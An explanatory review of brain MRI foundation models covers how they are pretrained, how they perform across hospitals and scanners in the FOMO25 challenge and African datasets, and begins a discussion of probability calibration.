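# Testing brain MRI foundation models for calibration, uncertainty and robustness across hospitals and scanners

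## What is a brain MRI foundation model, and what changes from one hospital to the next?

A foundation model for brain magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) is a neural network that researchers first train on a large, mostly unlabelled collection of head scans and then adapt to many separate tasks, such as finding a stroke, estimating a person's age from the shape of the brain or predicting whether a tumour carries a certain mutation. The first stage, called pretraining, needs no labels such as diagnoses. Researchers hope that the second stage will need only a few hundred labelled scans for tasks that used to take many thousands. This would help because hospitals hold enormous archives of MRI scans but have the staff to label very few of them. *Foundation models for brain imaging*, a 2026 systematic review, counted 143 foundation models for the brain up to January of that year, 92% of which accept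 MRI.

Such a model is often used at a hospital that supplied none of its training scans. That hospital's scanner may have a different manufacturer and settings, its patients may be older or sicker, and its radiologists may use a different rule to draw the edge of a tumour. Any of these differences can change the model's output.

### How an MRI scan gets its contrast

An MRI scanner holds the head in a strong magnetic field, which brings the hydrogen nuclei of the body's water slightly into alignment. A radio pulse disturbs the alignment, and a coil around the head picks up the weak signal that the nuclei emit while they settle back. Two time constants govern the settling, and both differ between tissues: T1 measures how fast the magnetisation regrows along the field, and T2 how fast the signal dies away as the nuclei drift out of step. The operator chooses two delays, the repetition time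 TR between one pulse and the next and the echo time TE between a pulse and the recording. For the simplest kind of scan, the spin echo, the brightness of a voxel (the small box of tissue behind one point of the image) is roughly

$$S = k\,\rho\,\left(1-e^{-TR/T_1}\right)\,e^{-TE/T_2}$$

where ρ is the density of water protons and k gathers up everything about the machine.

Scanner settings alone can reverse which tissue looks brighter. At 1.5 tesla, textbook values for white matter are a T1 of about 600 milliseconds and a T2 of about 80; for grey matter they are about 950 and 100. With TR at 500 and TE at 10, the two exponential factors multiply to 0.50 for white matter and 0.37 for grey, so white matter looks brighter. With TR at 4,000 and TE at 100, they multiply to 0.29 and 0.36, so grey matter looks brighter.

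The constant k is the reason why voxel intensities have no fixed unit. It depends on the coil, on the amplifier, on how far the tissue lies from the coil and on the scaling that the maker's software applies before it saves the file. A computed tomography (CT) scanner, by contrast, reports X-ray attenuation on a scale anchored at water and air, so a given number means much the same everywhere. Liu, Puonti and colleagues (2025), in *A Modality-agnostic Multi-task Foundation Model for Human Brain Imaging*, accordingly call CT a calibrated modality and MRI an uncalibrated one. (That sense of the word has nothing to do with the calibration of a model's probabilities.)

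An MRI sequence is a particular set of pulses and delays, and most of the data here come from four sequences. T1 images show anatomy, with white matter bright and fluid dark. For T1 with contrast agent (T1c or T1CE), the patient is first injected with gadolinium, which shortens T1 wherever it leaks out of damaged vessels and so makes many tumours appear bright. T2 images make fluid and swelling bright. FLAIR resembles T2 but uses an extra pulse to blank out the free fluid in and around the brain, so that lesions next to it stand out. *A foundation model for generalized brain MRI analysis* (Tak, Garomsa and colleagues, December 2024), the preprint that introduced the model BrainIAC, describes T1 as usual for studying development and dementia, T2 for outlining lesions, and FLAIR and T1CE for following brain tumours under treatment.

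### The same brain on two scanners

Clinical and research scanners range from 1.5 to 7 tesla. A stronger field gives more signal, but it makes the radio pulse less even across the head. It also lengthens T1, so the same TR and TE produce different contrast between grey and white matter. Manufacturers supply their own coils, pulse sequences and default settings, so two hospitals that both list "T1" in their protocols may be running different sequences.

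Reconstruction adds further differences. The scanner records spatial frequencies, known as k-space data, and software converts them into an image with a Fourier transform. If the scanner does not record the high frequencies, the image loses fine detail and shows ripples (Gibbs ringing) beside sharp edges. *Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?* (Mielcarz, Klaaby and Mehdipour Ghazi, 2026) simulates this and several other defects on real scans. It models uneven brightness, the bias field, as a smooth gain that equals 1 at the centre of the image and falls towards the corners. At the mildest setting, the farthest corner keeps about 55% of its brightness. Noise also changes brightness, because an MRI image stores magnitudes, which cannot be negative, so random noise brightens dark regions instead of averaging out.

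Slice thickness may be the most obvious difference between hospitals. *A Structured Review and Quantitative Profiling of Public Brain MRI Datasets* (Luu, Benedichuk and colleagues, 2025) reports voxel dimensions for 14 public datasets. Of nearly 17,000 images, 7,968 had voxels of equal length on all sides, 7,152 had mildly stretched voxels, and over 1,700 had voxels at least twice as long in one direction as in another. Slices in research collections are mostly about 1 millimetre thick, but some stroke and surgical scans have slices thicker than 4 millimetres, which can hide a small lesion.

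Preprocessing removes some of the differences between sites. Tak and colleagues use a typical pipeline that corrects the bias field, resamples every scan to 1-millimetre voxels, aligns it to a standard brain and strips away the skull. But resampling cannot recover detail lost to averaging within a thick slice. When Luu and colleagues passed fully preprocessed scans through a neural network, its features still differed measurably between datasets. Harmonisation uses statistical methods to try to remove more of the site differences.

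### Learning from unlabelled scans

About half of the visual encoders in the 2026 review are vision transformers (ViTs). A ViT cuts an image into patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers and updates each list using the others. The network that does this is the encoder, and the list it produces for a whole scan, often 768 numbers, is the embedding. Self-supervised pretraining trains the encoder on a task made from the scans themselves, and it has three main designs.

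One pretraining method hides parts of a scan and trains a network to fill them in. *Comparative Study of Anatomical and Learned Features in AI Models* (2026) crops each scan to a cube of 128 voxels a side, divides it into 512 smaller cubes and hides 384 of them. The loss is the mean squared difference between the reconstructed and true intensities, so an encoder that records a scan's contrast and noise along with its anatomy will reconstruct it better than one that records anatomy alone. In a variant called joint-embedding prediction, which NeuroVFM used to pretrain on 5.24 million CT and MRI volumes, the network predicts an embedding of the hidden part instead of its voxels.

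Contrastive learning works with pairs. The program makes two altered copies ("views") of each scan, and the network learns to give the two copies similar embeddings while pushing the embeddings of different scans apart. In the SimCLR method, which BrainIAC uses, the loss for a view i whose partner is j is

$$\ell_{ij} = -\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

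where z is an embedding, sim measures the angle between two of them and τ sets how sharply the loss punishes near misses. With the preprint's batches of 32 scans, each view has one partner to match and 62 others to avoid. The choice of alterations decides what the encoder learns to disregard. Tak and colleagues' preprint lists flips, blur, noise, rotation, scaling, shifting and cropping, and no change of contrast. Both views of a scan therefore share its contrast, while scans from other machines have a different one, and the network can use that difference to tell scans apart.

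In self-distillation, two copies of one network, a student and a teacher, receive different views of the same scan, and the student learns to reproduce the teacher's output without any comparison with other scans. The teacher's weights are not trained directly but are a moving average of the student's past weights, with each step keeping perhaps 99.9% of the old value. *A generalizable 3D framework and model for self-supervised learning in medical imaging* (Xu, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) describes 3DINO, a model trained on two large and eight small crops from each volume, with alterations that include random contrast changes and simulated Gibbs ringing. 3DINO's student also learns to match the teacher's output for patches that only the teacher can see, as in the hidden-patch design.

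Two teams have compared these designs on equal terms. In *Towards generalisable foundation models for brain MRI*, Mazher, Parker and Alexander (2026) found self-distillation best at detecting Alzheimer's disease, followed by hidden-patch training and then contrastive methods. In *MRI-CORE*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2025) also found self-distillation better than hidden-patch training at outlining bone and breast tissue. Both teams were choosing a method for their own model, and neither comparison covers many tasks.

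### The models that recur

The nine models below differ in almost every respect, so it is hard to attribute a difference in robustness to any one design choice.

| Model | Network | Pretraining data | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrainIAC | 3D ViT | 32,015 brain MRI scans, 16 datasets | Contrastive |
| BrainSegFounder | 3D Swin Transformer | 82,800 UK Biobank volumes, then tumour or stroke scans | Hidden patches, rotation and contrastive |
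| BrainFM | 3D U-Net | About 7,800 real brain images, plus synthetic ones | Supervised, five tasks |
| BrainFound | 2D ViT on slices | About 10,000 brain MRI volumes, after 142 million natural images | Self-distillation |
| BrainDINO | 2D ViT on slices | 6.6 million brain MRI slices, 20 datasets | Self-distillation |
| MRI-CORE | 2D ViT on slices | 116,806 MRI volumes, none of the brain | Self-distillation |
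| 3DINO | 3D ViT | Nearly 100,000 MRI, CT and PET volumes, over 10 organs | Self-distillation with hidden patches |
| SAM-Med3D | 3D version of the Segment Anything Model (SAM) | 22,000 medical images with 143,000 outlines | Supervised segmentation from clicked points |
| BiomedCLIP | Image encoder paired with a text encoder | 15 million figure–caption pairs from 4.4 million articles | Contrastive, image against text |

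BrainIAC exists in two versions. The preprint describes a convolutional network, ResNet50, and leaves transformers to future work because of the computation they need in three dimensions. The published model is a vision transformer (ViT). Cox, Liu and colleagues (2024) built *BrainSegFounder* for segmentation, which means outlining structures voxel by voxel. They pretrained it first on scans from 41,400 mostly healthy volunteers and then on the tumour or stroke scans of the task itself.

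BrainFM is a borderline case of a foundation model, since Liu and colleagues trained it with known answers for tasks such as anatomical segmentation and bias-field estimation. Its distinctive part is an image generator that takes a map of brain structures and gives each one a random brightness, so that the network cannot rely on any particular contrast. The generator uses only anatomy, and Liu and colleagues observe that the model performs poorly on scans in which disease has altered large regions.

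Mazher and colleagues started BrainFound from weights pretrained on natural photographs, which improved its performance substantially. For Alzheimer's disease in ADNI, a long-running American study, BrainFound reached an AUROC of 0.810, while a counterpart trained only on brain images reached 0.517. AUROC is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

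*Frozen Brain MRI Foundation Model Representations Generalize Across Clinical Tasks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BrainDINO, which also processes scans slice by slice. Dong and colleagues pretrained MRI-CORE without brain scans because they excluded protocols that show the face. Its brain results therefore come from an organ that was not in its pretraining data.

*SAM-Med3D* (2023) and *BiomedCLIP* (2023) introduced the two general medical models that learned from human annotation, outlines and captions respectively. Two model names can cause confusion. *A Foundation Model for Brain MRI with Dynamic Modality Integration* (2025) describes another model called BrainFM, and *A multi-modal foundation model for brain disease diagnosis and medical imaging* describes a Brainfound model that learned from CT and MRI slices with their clinical reports.

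### Frozen encoder or fine-tuning

A user can adapt a pretrained encoder in two ways. The lighter one keeps the encoder frozen, computes an embedding z for every labelled scan and fits a small model on top. If that model is linear, it is a linear probe, and for a yes-or-no question it amounts to

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot z+b)}}$$

With a 768-number embedding, the model has 769 values to learn, and a few hundred scans are more or less enough for that. Fine-tuning also trains the encoder's many millions of weights on the labelled scans, which can correct errors from pretraining but can also cause overfitting.

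Wu and colleagues tested BrainDINO with its encoder frozen and with it fine-tuned. In telling Alzheimer's patients from healthy people, the frozen encoder had an AUROC of 0.850 and the fine-tuned one 0.872, a difference that could be due to chance. On the harder task of detecting mild cognitive impairment with a tenth of the labels, the frozen encoder did better, with an AUROC of 0.652 against 0.579. Fine-tuning did better at predicting brain age, cutting the average error from 5.5 years to 3.3.

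The choice between freezing and fine-tuning seems to matter more for BrainIAC. Tak and colleagues fine-tuned it to predict mutations in the IDH gene, which help classify brain tumours called gliomas, and reached an AUROC of 0.76. Wu and colleagues froze BrainIAC, used the same public collection of tumour scans and got 0.583. The two experiments used different splits of the data and probably different versions of the network, so fine-tuning may not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap is large enough that a poor result for a frozen encoder should not be taken as evidence that the fine-tuned model would also do poorly.

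### What BrainIAC's developers tested

BrainIAC appears in most of the comparisons in this field, and later tests have challenged the claims made for it. The BrainIAC paper appeared in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2026. It covers 48,965 scans and seven tasks, according to *AI Tool Predicts Brain Age, Cancer Survival, and Other Disease Signals*, an announcement from Mass General Brigham, the hospital group where the team works. *How Much MRI Preprocessing Is Enough?* (2026) lists the tasks as sequence recognition, brain age, mild cognitive impairment, IDH mutation, survival, time to stroke and tumour segmentation. Hall (2026), in *A Closer Look at the Potential of AI Foundation Models*, names the three models BrainIAC was compared with: MedicalNet (an older network pretrained on medical images of many kinds), BrainSegFounder and "Scratch", the same network as BrainIAC trained from random weights.

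These tasks need different scores. Balanced accuracy is the share of correct answers in each class, averaged over the classes. It matters for uneven data like the IDH test set that Wu and colleagues used, where 73 of 92 tumours lacked the mutation. A program that always answers "no mutation" is right 79% of the time on that set but has a balanced accuracy of 50%. Segmentation is usually scored with Dice, which is twice the volume that the predicted and true outlines share, divided by the sum of their two volumes. Dice runs from 0 to 1.

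The preprint covers four of the seven tasks and tests two of them, brain age and survival, on scans from outside the training datasets. The external brain age set had 1,072 scans from four other collections. With a fifth of the training data, BrainIAC's average error there was 3.95 years, against 6.89 for training from scratch and 7.61 for MedicalNet. The advantage disappeared when all 3,882 training scans were used. For one-year survival with the aggressive brain cancer glioblastoma, BrainIAC's AUROC was 0.68 on patients held back from the training collection and 0.62 on 134 patients from another. Training from scratch reached 0.51 on those 134 patients.

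The tests of sequence recognition and IDH mutation prediction used only held-out scans from the collections used for training. The IDH test had 99 scans and gave an AUROC of 0.76 (95% interval 0.61 to 0.90). Tak and colleagues also digitally altered the contrast, bias field and Gibbs ringing of test scans. BrainIAC generally held up better than the models it was compared with, most clearly in the two tasks with the least training data.

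These scores provide little information about whether a model's probabilities are accurate. AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so doubling the odds it gives every patient would leave the AUROC unchanged but make the probabilities wrong, and so damage the model's calibration.

### Four kinds of shift

A distribution shift is a systematic difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Four kinds matter for brain MRI, and they need different remedies.

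An acquisition shift changes the image but not the brain. For example, a model trained to find strokes on 1-millimetre slices might be given 5-millimetre slices from an emergency department. This is the only kind of shift that better physics or image correction could, in principle, undo.

In a population shift, the people being scanned differ. BrainDINO's error in estimating age was 2.3 years for children under ten and 10.5 years for people over 70, so a clinic for the elderly would get much less accurate age estimates than a children's hospital, even with identical scanners. Ancestry and general health can also differ. *Evaluating the Generalization of Neuroimaging Foundation Models on African Brain MRI* (2026) tests four frozen models on scans from Africa, which the usual collections barely cover.

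Prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition, can change even if scans of sick patients and scans of healthy patients each look the same as before. For example, a classifier might detect 80% of IDH mutations and correctly clear 80% of tumours without one. In a group like Wu and colleagues' test set, where 21% of tumours are mutated, its positive results are right about half the time. In a clinic that sees mostly slow-growing gliomas, where 70% are mutated, they are right 90% of the time. AUROC is the same in both places, but the correct probability for a given scan differs.

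A labelling shift changes what counts as the right answer, even when the scans and patients stay the same. The BraTS collections, the standard public data for brain tumours, define a "whole tumour" that includes the surrounding swelling and a "tumour core" that does not. Suppose a model has learned to trace the whole tumour, but a new hospital's radiologists outline only the core. If the core fills half the whole tumour's volume, a perfect tracing of the whole tumour scores a Dice of 0.67 against their outlines. Diagnoses of mild cognitive impairment have the same problem, but it is harder to see because they rest on clinical criteria that one memory clinic may apply more strictly than another.

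In public data, the four kinds usually occur together. Luu and colleagues count 54 datasets with 538,031 subjects, more than 500,000 of them from UK Biobank. That appears to be the study's total enrolment, since Cox and colleagues obtained brain images for only 44,172 of its participants up to 2022. The largest datasets contain healthy or ageing people, while tumours, strokes and multiple sclerosis are found in small datasets from other scanners. A network trained on the pooled scans can therefore distinguish many of the sick from the healthy by the scanner's effect on the image.

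## How much accuracy do the models keep at a hospital they have not seen?

A hospital can be new to a foundation model if its scans were missing from the pretraining data or from the labelled data used to adapt the model to a task. Many published tests cover only the first case, because they split the patients of one collection into training and test sets. The test scans then come from the same scanners and patient population as the training scans, and were labelled in the same way.

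The FOMO25 challenge, held with the medical image computing conference MICCAI 2025, covered both cases. Teams adapted their models on scans from India and the United States, and the organisers ran the finished models on scans from Denmark. *Towards Brain MRI Foundation Models for the Clinic* (Munk, Cerri and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

### How FOMO25 worked

The organisers released a pretraining set of 60,529 unlabelled scans from 11,187 people, drawn from 16 public sources. Teams in the Method Track could pretrain only on these scans, while teams in the Open Track could use any data, including private archives. Sixteen teams produced the 19 models in the final ranking. Each team fine-tuned its pretrained network separately for three tasks and submitted sealed programs, so no team could access the test scans.

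The tasks were to detect an infarct (tissue killed by a blocked blood supply), outline a meningioma (a tumour of the membranes around the brain) and estimate a person's age.

| Task | Cases for fine-tuning | Danish validation cases | Danish test cases | Mean age, fine-tuning and test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infarct | 21, India | 80 | 320 | 62 and 64 |
| Meningioma | 23, India | 25 | 107 | 48 and 67 |
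| Brain age | 200, Boston | 200 | 800 | 62 and 49 |

The organisers deliberately provided few labels, to imitate a hospital that cannot spare radiologists for annotation. The data differ between countries partly because the scans came from several makers' machines at 1.5 and 3 tesla, and partly because the populations differ. On average, the Danish meningioma patients were 19 years older than the Indian ones, and the Danish people in the age task were 13 years younger than the Bostonians. The labelling rule hardly changed, because the same two doctors drew or checked the infarct and meningioma labels for both countries.

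### The scores in Denmark

Munk and colleagues compared the entries with two kinds of baseline network that had no pretraining. The out-of-domain baseline was trained on the same Indian or Boston scans that the teams received, and the in-domain baseline was trained on the Danish validation set. For meningioma, both were nnU-Net, a program that configures a segmentation network to suit its training data. For the other tasks, both were convolutional networks with 90 million weights. The baseline scores below are calculated from the gaps the paper reports between each baseline and the best Method Track model.

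| Task | Best Method Track model | Best Open Track model | In-domain baseline | Out-of-domain baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infarct (AUROC) | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Meningioma (Dice) | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Brain age (mean error, years) | 11.0 | 6.8 | 13.1 | 16.8 |

Pretraining helped. Sixteen of the 19 models ranked above the out-of-domain baseline, which on infarcts did little better than guessing.

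The absolute scores are still low. If a predicted outline has the same volume as the tumour, a Dice of 0.26 means that about a quarter of it lies inside the tumour. Twelve of the 19 models scored below 0.10. Foreign labels can explain only part of the difficulty, because the in-domain baseline, which learned from Danish scans, reached only 0.24. The task was also hard because the scans had slices over 4 millimetres thick and no sequence used contrast agent, which meningiomas usually take up strongly. The organisers did not measure how closely two doctors agree on these outlines, so there is no human score for comparison.

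The age errors can also be compared with those of a program that guesses the same age for everyone. Ages in the Danish test set have a standard deviation of 17 years. If they follow a roughly bell-shaped curve, guessing the average Danish age would give an average error of about 14 years, and the in-domain baseline was only slightly better than that. Guessing the average Boston age would give an error of about 17 years, and the out-of-domain baseline, at 16.8 years, did no better.

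Part of the error was an offset. Predictions from the teams MaastrichtU-CDS and TUKE had the same correlation with true age (0.60), but the mean error was 16.2 years for MaastrichtU-CDS and 12.0 years for TUKE, which had applied a linear correction for age bias after training. One entry did much better than the rest, with an error of 6.8 years, and Munk and colleagues cite it as evidence that supervised learning remains very competitive where large labelled datasets exist.

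FOMO25 measured how well the models performed in Denmark, but not how much accuracy they lost compared with their home sites, because the organisers had no test patients from India or Boston. They also did not score calibration.

### What "surpassing in-domain training" means

Munk and colleagues report that the best models adapted on foreign scans outperformed specialist models trained in-domain. The in-domain networks, however, had very little training data. They describe the Danish validation set as notably larger than the fine-tuning set, but this was clearly true only for infarcts, with 80 cases against 21. The two sets had 25 and 23 cases for meningioma, and 200 each for brain age. A pretrained network with a few foreign labels can therefore match or beat one without pretraining that has a few local labels. The organisers say their results do not cover hospitals with thousands of labelled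 scans of their own.

Three different teams supplied the three best Method Track scores. The team with the best infarct detector, ashash, had a meningioma Dice of 0.003 and the second-worst age error in its track. Choosing the best of ten models after seeing the test scores also favours lucky ones, which matters most for meningioma, where the lead over the in-domain baseline was under two Dice points on 107 patients. (The baseline had a smaller advantage of the same sort, since the organisers reported whichever nnU-Net variant did better on the test set.)

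The teams also had some help from Danish data. They never received the validation scans, but they could submit to the validation queue as often as they liked and keep the version that scored best. The organisers processed 322 of these submissions. Many teams also averaged several fine-tuned networks, whereas the baselines for infarcts and age appear to have been single networks. Some of the teams' lead may therefore come from careful engineering rather than pretraining, and Munk and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate the two.

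### How the organisers ranked the models

Each model's overall rank is the average of its ranks on the three tasks, which are themselves averages. FOMO2JOMO, the Method Track winner, came second on infarcts, fourth on meningioma and first on brain age, for an overall rank of 2.3 (7/3). These ranks depend on which other teams take part. The original FOMO25 leaderboard included an eleventh Method Track team, FARM, that is absent from the paper. TUKE and MaastrichtU-CDS shared third place on that leaderboard, but the paper ranks MaastrichtU-CDS third and TUKE fourth, even though neither team's scores changed.

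Munk and colleagues used two methods to estimate how much of the models' ranking was due to chance. One was the bootstrap, in which a computer draws a new test set of the same size from the original test patients, allowing repeats, and recalculates all the ranks. After 10,000 rounds, the middle 95% of a model's ranks form its interval. The interval accounts for chance in which patients were tested, but not in which 21 or 23 patients were used for fine-tuning. With so few fine-tuning patients, their selection may be the larger source of chance.

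The permutation test compares two models at a time. For each patient the computer swaps the two models' predictions or leaves them alone, at random, and then recalculates the difference in rank. If the two models were equally good, the real difference should look like a typical shuffled one. With m shuffles, b of which give a difference at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{m+1}$$

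Here m was 100,000, and the added ones are a standard correction that keeps p from being zero. For each pair of models, the organisers kept the largest of the three tasks' p-values. They then went through the models in order of average rank and put those with no significant difference at the 5% level into the same tier.

The Method Track had five tiers. FOMO2JOMO was alone in the top tier, and the in-domain baseline shared the second tier with four models. One of these, Dolphins_creators, also had a better average rank than the baseline, but the difference was not significant. In the Open Track, the in-domain baseline was alone in the top tier, so no model significantly beat it overall.

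FOMO2JOMO's significant lead over the in-domain baseline is odd. The organisers kept the largest p-value so that a model would count as superior only if it won on all three tasks, but FOMO2JOMO's meningioma Dice was 0.10 and the baseline's was 0.24. The tests were probably two-sided, so a large difference in either direction would give a small p-value. The two models probably differed clearly on every task, with FOMO2JOMO ahead on two and well behind on the third.

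### Which kinds of pretraining travelled best

Models pretrained to fill in hidden patches did relatively better at segmentation, and models that combined this with a contrastive objective did relatively better at classification. There was only one task of each kind, so the pattern could just as well be specific to meningiomas and infarcts.

Network size mattered little. The winning network had 18.9 million weights and trained on a single graphics processor, while another team's network of 102 million weights came sixth. Longer pretraining did not help either. The company Raidium came sixth in the Open Track with a model pretrained on an estimated million or more CT and MRI scans. Comparing the two tracks is a poor test of whether more data helps, though, because many Open Track teams reused models from a closely related contest with a similar amount of data. No team entered a three-dimensional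 self-distillation model, so the contest did not test the design behind 3DINO.

In SSL3D, the other large contest at MICCAI 2025, the organisers did all the fine-tuning themselves. The organisers, at the German Cancer Research Center, supplied 114,570 volumes from 34,191 people and limited entrants to two network designs of about 100 million weights each. Differences between entries therefore came from pretraining, which FOMO25 could not guarantee. However, SSL3D was a narrower test of generalisation, and Munk and colleagues describe its evaluation as largely in-domain and well annotated. *An OpenMind for 3D Medical Vision Self-Supervised Learning* (Wald, 2025) used the same collection of scans to compare existing methods and found that pretrained networks can outperform a strong nnU-Net trained from scratch.

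Gordaliza, Banus and colleagues won tracks in both contests. Their paper, *From 100,000+ images to winning the first brain MRI foundation model challenges* (2026), describes convolutional networks whose embedding has two parts. One part must stay the same across all the MRI sequences of a person's brain, so it should record anatomy, and the other holds whatever varies with the sequence. This was meant to keep the network from learning accidental features of the scans. In SSL3D, convolutional entries scored higher than transformers, by 2.5% in average Dice over four segmentation tasks and by 8% in accuracy over three classification tasks.

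Results from the FOMO25 contest do not support Gordaliza and colleagues' conclusion that robust performance across sites and reliable uncertainty estimates are achievable today. Their winning entry, FOMO2JOMO, had a meningioma Dice of 0.10, and the contest did not score uncertainty.

### FOMO26

The 2026 edition keeps the three tasks of FOMO25 and adds four, according to the FOMO26 website. One new task is to outline the trigeminal nerve and the vessels around it, which helps surgeons plan operations for facial pain. Another is to detect polymicrogyria, a rare malformation in which the brain's surface has too many small folds.

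The other two tasks allow no fine-tuning, so the linear-probing task removes the engineering differences that confused the results of FOMO25. The fairness task uses the same set-up and compares scores between demographic groups. The listed metrics are AUROC, F1 (a score that combines missed cases with false alarms), segmentation scores, and age error and correlation, and again none of them measures calibration.

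The pretraining set is about five times larger than before. The website lists 306,303 scans, while *FOMO26*, the design record by Cerri, Munk and colleagues, lists 318,877 from 59,969 people. The test sets are still hidden and come from several institutions. Each task has several hundred to several thousand test cases, so small differences between models should be easier to tell from chance.

The organisers planned to announce the results at MICCAI 2026, held in Strasbourg from 27 September to 1 October (Maier 2026, *Eleven Papers and Two Challenge Wins*). They do not appear to have published a ranking as of early December.

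### African hospitals

*Do Medical Foundation Models Generalize on the African Brain?* (Mouheb, Mosquera Rojas and colleagues, 2026) tested BrainIAC and 3DINO on two African datasets and on two from richer countries for the same two tasks. The dementia task used T1 scans of 50 people in Nigeria and 97 in the United States. The tumour outlining task used scans from 146 patients in BraTS-Africa, a collection from several Sub-Saharan centres, and 150 in the Erasmus Glioma Dataset from the Netherlands.

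They split each dataset in half at random five times, training on one half and testing on the other. As far as their developers report, neither encoder was pretrained on these datasets. Only the small model on top of each encoder was trained on data from the African hospitals, which makes this an easier test than FOMO25. The table gives their results with frozen encoders and with convolutional networks that they trained from scratch.

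| Model | Dementia, Nigeria (AUROC) | Dementia, US (AUROC) | Tumour, Africa (Dice) | Tumour, Netherlands (Dice) | Tumour, Netherlands, 700 training scans (Dice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| BrainIAC | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| 3DINO | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

For dementia, the pretrained encoders gave almost no advantage over a network trained on 25 Nigerian or about 50 American scans. Partial fine-tuning with LoRA, which adds a few trainable weights to a frozen network, raised the scores by 0.01 or 0.02. For tumours, 3DINO had a clear lead with about 75 training scans but none with 700. Its lead with few scans agrees with FOMO25, where labels were also scarce.

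MedSAM2, a segmentation model, did better still on the African tumours, with a Dice of 0.86 and no training on them. However, it needs a box around the tumour on one slice. The researchers took this box from the correct outline, but in a clinic somebody would have to find the tumour first.

Mouheb and colleagues conclude that the models have no inherent bias against African patients and that the size of a dataset matters more than where it comes from. The tumour results are consistent with this, but the two collections also differ in tumour type, since 51 of the 146 African patients had tumours other than gliomas.

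The Nigerian dementia result is much weaker evidence because the healthy volunteers were far younger than the patients. *Evaluating the Generalization of Neuroimaging Foundation Models on African Brain MRI* reports that, across the whole Nigerian collection, the 31 people with dementia had a mean age of 65 (standard deviation 14) and the 35 controls had a mean age of 34 (standard deviation 13). If ages in both groups are roughly normally distributed, age alone would separate the groups with an AUROC of about 0.95, well above any model's score in the table. Recognising older brains could therefore account for all of the Nigerian scores, and Mouheb and colleagues warn that age may be part of the explanation.

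*Evaluating the Generalization* reaches a more pessimistic conclusion from the same collection. It compared linear probes on four frozen encoders (BrainIAC, NeuroVFM, Neuro-JEPA and Primus) with a 3D vision transformer trained from scratch at telling apart dementia, Parkinson's disease and healthy controls. With T1 and T2 scans together, NeuroVFM and Primus had an accuracy of 41% and a balanced accuracy of 33%, the same as always answering "dementia". The transformer trained from scratch reached 53% and 48%.

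The most likely cause of this result is the way the probes were trained, rather than the encoders. BrainIAC's probe could hardly identify the healthy controls, although they were about 30 years younger than the patients. Mouheb and colleagues used the same encoder, frozen, and scans from the same collection to separate controls from dementia patients. However, adding Parkinson's patients makes the task harder, since they were about as old as the dementia patients.

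The winning transformer may not have learned much about disease either. Its attribution maps, which show the image regions that most influenced its answers, had a hot spot at one edge of the image for nearly every sequence. With five test folds and about 80 people, its lead in accuracy was significant only for T1 scans.

### A plain network as the yardstick

Developers of foundation models mostly compare them with other foundation models. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Neuro-JEPA, which learned by joint-embedding prediction from 1.55 million scans at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York. The paper also compares it with a plain convolutional network (CNN) with four layers and 32 million weights, trained from scratch for each task.

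The comparison covered 41 combinations of task and sequence from 12 public datasets. Three existing models scored below the plain CNN's average AUROC of 0.748: NeuroVFM at 0.741, BrainIAC at 0.728 and VoCo, which was trained only on CT scans, at 0.721. Neuro-JEPA scored 0.785. The gaps were wider on brain age, where the average error was 3.3 years for the CNN, 4.4 for NeuroVFM, 5.4 for BrainIAC, 6.2 for VoCo and 2.8 for Neuro-JEPA.

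The AUROC intervals of the CNN and the three older models overlap heavily, so the results suggest that the older models were no better than the CNN, not that they were worse. The researchers also fine-tuned NeuroVFM less fully than the others, which may have hurt its performance. They were comparing their own model with other people's, and such comparisons usually favor the researchers' own model.

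All of these scores come from patients in the same dataset that supplied the training labels, so they are a poor guide to whether a pretrained model would lose less accuracy than the CNN at an unfamiliar hospital. The datasets range from under two hundred to several thousand scans, and most are much larger than those the FOMO25 teams had. The result therefore fits the same pattern as FOMO25 and the Dutch tumours, in which pretraining helps most when labels are few and a plain network catches up as labels are added.

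Huang and colleagues tested Neuro-JEPA at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, which had supplied none of its pretraining scans. Its lead in AUROC over the three older models was 1.6 to 8.5 points there, compared with 5.3 to 9.5 points at NYU Langone. They attribute the difference to pretraining within a single hospital system. In a separate analysis at NYU, scores on T2 and FLAIR scans also varied with the make of scanner, and most of the pretraining scans came from Siemens machines.

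The researchers also tested fine-tuned classifiers on other collections without further training, which is the closest match to real use. Neuro-JEPA classifiers for Alzheimer's disease and for amyloid (a protein that builds up in the disease) went from NACC to ADNI, both American research collections. A classifier for haematomas (collections of leaked blood) went from Massachusetts General to NYU. In most of these transfers, the researchers found no substantial loss in performance compared with a classifier trained and tested in the same place.

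This is encouraging, but the haematoma transfer was an easier test than it appears. The classifier was tested at NYU, the one hospital system whose scans had been used to pretrain Neuro-JEPA's encoder. Transfer from NYU to Massachusetts General would have tested both the classifier and the encoder on an unfamiliar hospital.

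## How is calibration measured, and what can distort the measure?

FOMO25 ranked its models by AUROC, Dice and age error, but a model can do well on all three even if every probability it gives is wrong. This matters when a doctor acts on those probabilities. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a comparison of two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk on two million patients. QRISK2 and NICE Framingham had almost the same AUROC (0.771 and 0.776), but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At a treatment threshold of 20%, NICE Framingham would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for QRISK2.

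### What counts as a correct probability

Suppose a model gives each patient a probability S of having some condition, and Y is 1 for patients who have it and 0 for the rest. By the definition in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, the model is calibrated if

$$P(Y=1\mid S=r)=r \quad\text{for every } r$$

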